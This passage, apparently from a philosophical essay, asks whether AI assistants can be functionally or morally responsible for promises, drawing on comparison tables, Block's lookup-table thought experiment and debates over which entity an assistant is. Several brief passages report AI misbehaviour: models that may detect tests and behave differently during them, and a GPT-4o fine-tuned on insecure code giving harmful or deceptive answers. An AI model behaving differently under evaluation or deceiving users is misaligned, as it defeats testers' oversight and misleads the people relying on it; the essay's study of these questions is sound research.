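| Case | Standing | Challenge | Withdrawal | Editing | Own words | Unfamiliar situations | Moral conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
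| Thermostat | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Recorded announcement | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Booking database | Yes | No | In part | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Language model without memory | Within a chat | Within a chat | Within a chat | Within a chat | Within a chat | Within a chat, in part | Not at present, on most views |
| Language model with a commitment record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | Not at present, on most views |
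| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Person with severe amnesia | Briefly | Briefly | Briefly | Briefly | Briefly | Briefly | Yes, for what he does now |

A thermostat passes the editing test because changing its setting from 20°C to 22°C changes when it turns on the heating. But anyone can change the setting by turning the dial, and the thermostat can't give or assess a reason for it, so passing this test isn't enough for functional responsibility. A recorded announcement fails the test even though someone can replace the recording, because the recording is the message the machine plays, not a record of what it has already announced.

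The booking database is harder to classify. It can restrict name changes to authorised people, log who entered each name, and pass corrections on to the boarding pass. But if a passenger shows the check-in clerk that the name conflicts with her passport, the database does nothing until the clerk changes the name. It stores what others have entered and makes no claims that it could defend or withdraw. An assistant that does make such claims could still use the database as its record.

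A language model without memory can pass the tests only while the earlier exchange is in its context window. Even then, the experiments on promises and challenges suggest that many models would fail some of the tests. Such a model can be functionally responsible for its claim about Friday while the customer is still chatting, but not for a promise that falls due after she closes the chat, because by then the promise no longer affects anything the model does.

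Adding a commitment record extends the period if the system uses the record. A model that records a cancellation and then ignores it, as Llama sometimes did in Wei and colleagues' experiment, shouldn't get the "yes" entries in the table.

A company can pass every test by relying on both its staff and its files. If the clerk who promised the correction leaves, a colleague can read the file, make the correction and explain any delay. The company's entry in the moral column is disputed. Gudmunsen notes that theories of group agency commonly treat a group's intentional states as functional states that others can interpret as beliefs or aims, and argues that many artificial agents would have such states by the same standard. But a company also draws on its employees' moral understanding. If it replaced them all with programs that used its files equally well, its entries in the first six columns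 might stay the same, but the case for blaming it would be much weaker.

A person with amnesia shows the opposite pattern to the model with a record. Suppose a retired travel agent with amnesia promises to correct his neighbour's booking. For ten minutes he can defend what he said about the deadline and accept a correction. By evening the promise no longer affects what he does, and his neighbour would probably excuse him for breaking it. But if he insults her, she can fairly resent it, because he knows what he is doing and why it is wrong. If he writes his promises in a notebook and checks it every morning, he can also pass the functional tests from one day to the next.

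Beckmann and Butlin discuss two cases. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, kept his memories after an iron rod went through his frontal lobe, but his character changed. Because he remembered his earlier promises, he could still act on them, although people who knew him said that he was "no longer Gage". In the television series *Pantheon*, captors upload an engineer called Chanda to a computer, run several copies of him at once and wipe their memories every day. Each copy has the same skills and values but can't act on a promise that another copy made, or that it made itself the day before. A language model without memory is in much the same position.

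### A lookup table that passes the tests

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes an imaginary machine that shows a limit of behavioural tests. Its programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one side's replies all make sense. Each time someone types a message, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the conversation so far, picks one at random and types its next line. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can reply sensibly to anything.

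Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's brilliant games are not evidence that he is brilliant. Similarly, the machine repeats replies that its programmers thought of.

Nobody could build the full list. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what intelligence is.

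An airline's version could list customers' messages together with every policy text the airline might publish. After the promise to Ms Lindqvist, it would find a conversation in which the assistant kept the promise and follow it line by line. It would pass the standing, challenge and withdrawal tests. It would even pass the editing test, because it searches by the conversation so far. If an engineer deleted the promise from that text, it would find conversations in which nobody had promised anything.

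The working definition of functional responsibility is therefore too broad. This machine records what it has said, and the record changes what it does. But nothing in the machine works out what a promise requires, because the programmers did that separately for every conversation on the list. The definition should also require that a stored commitment guide conduct through a process the system uses for other commitments and situations.

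An engineer can check this by changing the process instead of the record. If she disables the step that identifies who received a promise, a system with a shared process should make errors about standing across many customers and kinds of promise. The lookup table has no such step, and if she garbles one listed reply, only that reply goes wrong.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's conclusion and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. If that is right, a better conversation might show that the machine lacks intelligence without anyone inspecting its internals. But functional responsibility is defined partly by how a record produces conduct, so internal organisation would matter to functional responsibility even if Block were wrong about intelligence.

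For real systems, behaviour is still useful evidence. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out. No airline could store a reply to every possible conversation, so an assistant that handled many unfamiliar promises correctly would probably be doing more than looking up answers.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes, with qualifications, that language models are not just approximate lookup tables. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a possible hierarchy of mechanisms, from shallow statistical associations to more sophisticated ones. A model might therefore have memorised a polite apology but compute who may cancel a promise, or the reverse, so engineers would have to check each ability separately.

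### Training to the test, and learned regularities

If developers know the tests, they can train a model to pass them. They might add thousands of dialogues in which a customer cancels a promise and a friend tries to but can't. The model could then learn to track who has the standing to cancel a promise, or it could learn something narrower, such as ignoring anyone introduced as a friend.

Passing the tests would be weak evidence if they resembled the training dialogues. A tester can make the tests harder to anticipate by using new kinds of promise, swapping the speakers' roles and keeping some cases secret. A model might also learn to detect tests and behave differently in them, so the tester should compare the results with records of ordinary use. She can also edit a stored promise and check whether the model's conduct changes in newly invented cases.

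Training on a narrow task can have broad effects. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model gave harmful or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, while models trained on secure code gave none. Beckmann and Butlin's explanation is that training shifted the model towards a general "evil" character that it could already produce. So one can't assume that a model trained on a few kinds of promise has learned only about those kinds.

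If training does produce a general ability to track commitments, it is no objection that someone trained it. Parents teach children to keep promises, and the children can still become reliable promisers. Block similarly thinks that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even though people had designed it. Training is a more serious problem for moral responsibility, since Gudmunsen doubts that most designed systems could be autonomous enough to be responsible.

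A sceptic can accept that a model has a general ability and still call it a learned regularity. On this view, the model has learned, for example, that certain outputs usually follow promises and others follow cancellations by the right person. That may describe its outputs accurately, but it leaves open what produces the regularity, since a person who always keeps her promises also behaves regularly.

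Modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock (five hours after nine is two), illustrates the difference. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) reports research in which a model first memorised answers to such sums, then learned a general method, and finally lost the parts it had used for memorising. A model could answer the practice sums correctly both before and after this change, but different structures would produce the answers. Testing it on new sums or examining its internal workings would reveal the change.

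Two assistants might keep the same hundred promises, one through a hundred learned associations and the other by consulting a stored commitment. Only the second would be functionally responsible under the revised definition, whether its developers wrote the process that consults the commitment or the model learned it.

Chang and Chang are more sceptical about the model. They accept that trained models have some internal structure, but argue that training doesn't guarantee sound reasoning and that the structure isn't available in a form others can check. They propose keeping the record outside the model. This makes an assistant easier to test, but what passes the test may be the model and the record together, rather than the model alone.

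### Which entity is responsible

So far, "the assistant" has meant the model together with its memory, its tools and the program that connects them. Philosophers have considered other candidates for what people talk to when they use a chatbot, and how we judge Tuesday's promise depends on which one we choose.

| Candidate | Functionally responsible for the promise on Wednesday? | Consequence for moral responsibility |
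|---|---|---|
| The weights | No, because the promise didn't change them | They may underlie a character's values, but they also serve unrelated conversations |
| One conversation | Only if Ms Lindqvist returns to it | Nothing remains to blame once it ends |
| The assistant character | Only if something gives it access to the promise | It has the values that blame would address, if anything does |
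| The model with its memory and tools | Yes, if the record guides its conduct | It may outlast the model that made the promise |

The weights contain general abilities that the assistant needs to keep a promise, but no trace of this particular promise. The hardware is also a poor candidate because, as Beckmann and Butlin explain, successive replies in a conversation may come from servers in different states, and one processor may be handling many conversations at once.

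In the Simons Foundation seminar *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that when people talk to language models, they talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a forum post, explains this view with an online shopping cart, which may run on computers around the world but still holds the same items when the shopper returns. Chalmers calls the sequence that carries a conversation forward a thread, which can continue even if the company switches models partway through.

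Beckmann and Butlin argue that switching models produces a new mind. In one example, Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line and guided it to "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive those words but not the stored activations containing the plan, and might finish with "habit".

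This may well be a good reason to count two minds, but it is a weaker reason to count two promisers, because the assistant's promise to correct the booking is in the text, where the new model can read it and act on it. The switch might erase an unspoken plan to mention the airport desk, but Ms Lindqvist could not have relied on a plan that nobody told her about.

Others doubt that anything persists even within one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin report that Jonathan Birch calls the apparent speaker a "persisting interlocutor illusion", because he thinks successive steps of processing are too weakly connected to sustain a persisting speaker. They reply that stored activations carry much more from step to step than the transcript does. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, a prediction that follows 100 tokens draws on about 64,000 separate links to them. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence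 of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) also argues against Birch, defending the idea that the characters people talk to could have minds and persist.

Functional responsibility doesn't depend on how this argument is settled, because a system can use a record without being a mind. Even if Birch is right that no persisting speaker made the promise to Ms Lindqvist, the airline's system could still correct her booking because of that promise.

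The assistant character is a more substantial candidate than it might seem. Beckmann and Butlin think models may have a few stable characters, including the helpful assistant, although they acknowledge that the evidence is limited. They cite a study in which researchers had three models play 275 roles and compared the models' activations. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. Beckmann and Butlin also suggest two ways such a character might be a mind.

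One possibility is that a mind lasts as long as a single character is active in a conversation. On that view, if the assistant promised Ms Lindqvist the correction and she later led it to claim to be a ghost, she would be talking to a new mind. It would be strange if this cancelled the promise, because the new character still has access to the text and the stored activations, and the airline's record still lists the correction as due.

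The other possibility is that the same character is one mind in all its conversations. That mind could believe in one chat that the deadline is Friday and in another that it is Thursday, because different users told it different things. Beckmann and Butlin accept this structure as strange but possible. The character would be too broad to bear functional responsibility, though, because the part of it that answers a bank's customers has no access to the airline's promises and can't keep or withdraw them.

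The model with its memory and tools is therefore the best candidate to be responsible for a promise that has to last overnight. It can find the promise, change the booking and tell Ms Lindqvist if something goes wrong. If the airline disconnects the booking tool, the system can no longer correct the booking, even though the weights, the conversation and the character are unchanged.

The same choice works less well for moral responsibility. If an AI system ever met the moral conditions, its understanding and values would depend mainly on the model and the character it had adopted, while the promise would be in a record that any later model could use. Suppose such a model carelessly promised Ms Lindqvist a correction that it had reason to think was impossible, and the airline replaced the model that night. The new model would have to tell her on Wednesday that the correction couldn't be made,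 but it wouldn't deserve blame for the old model's carelessness.
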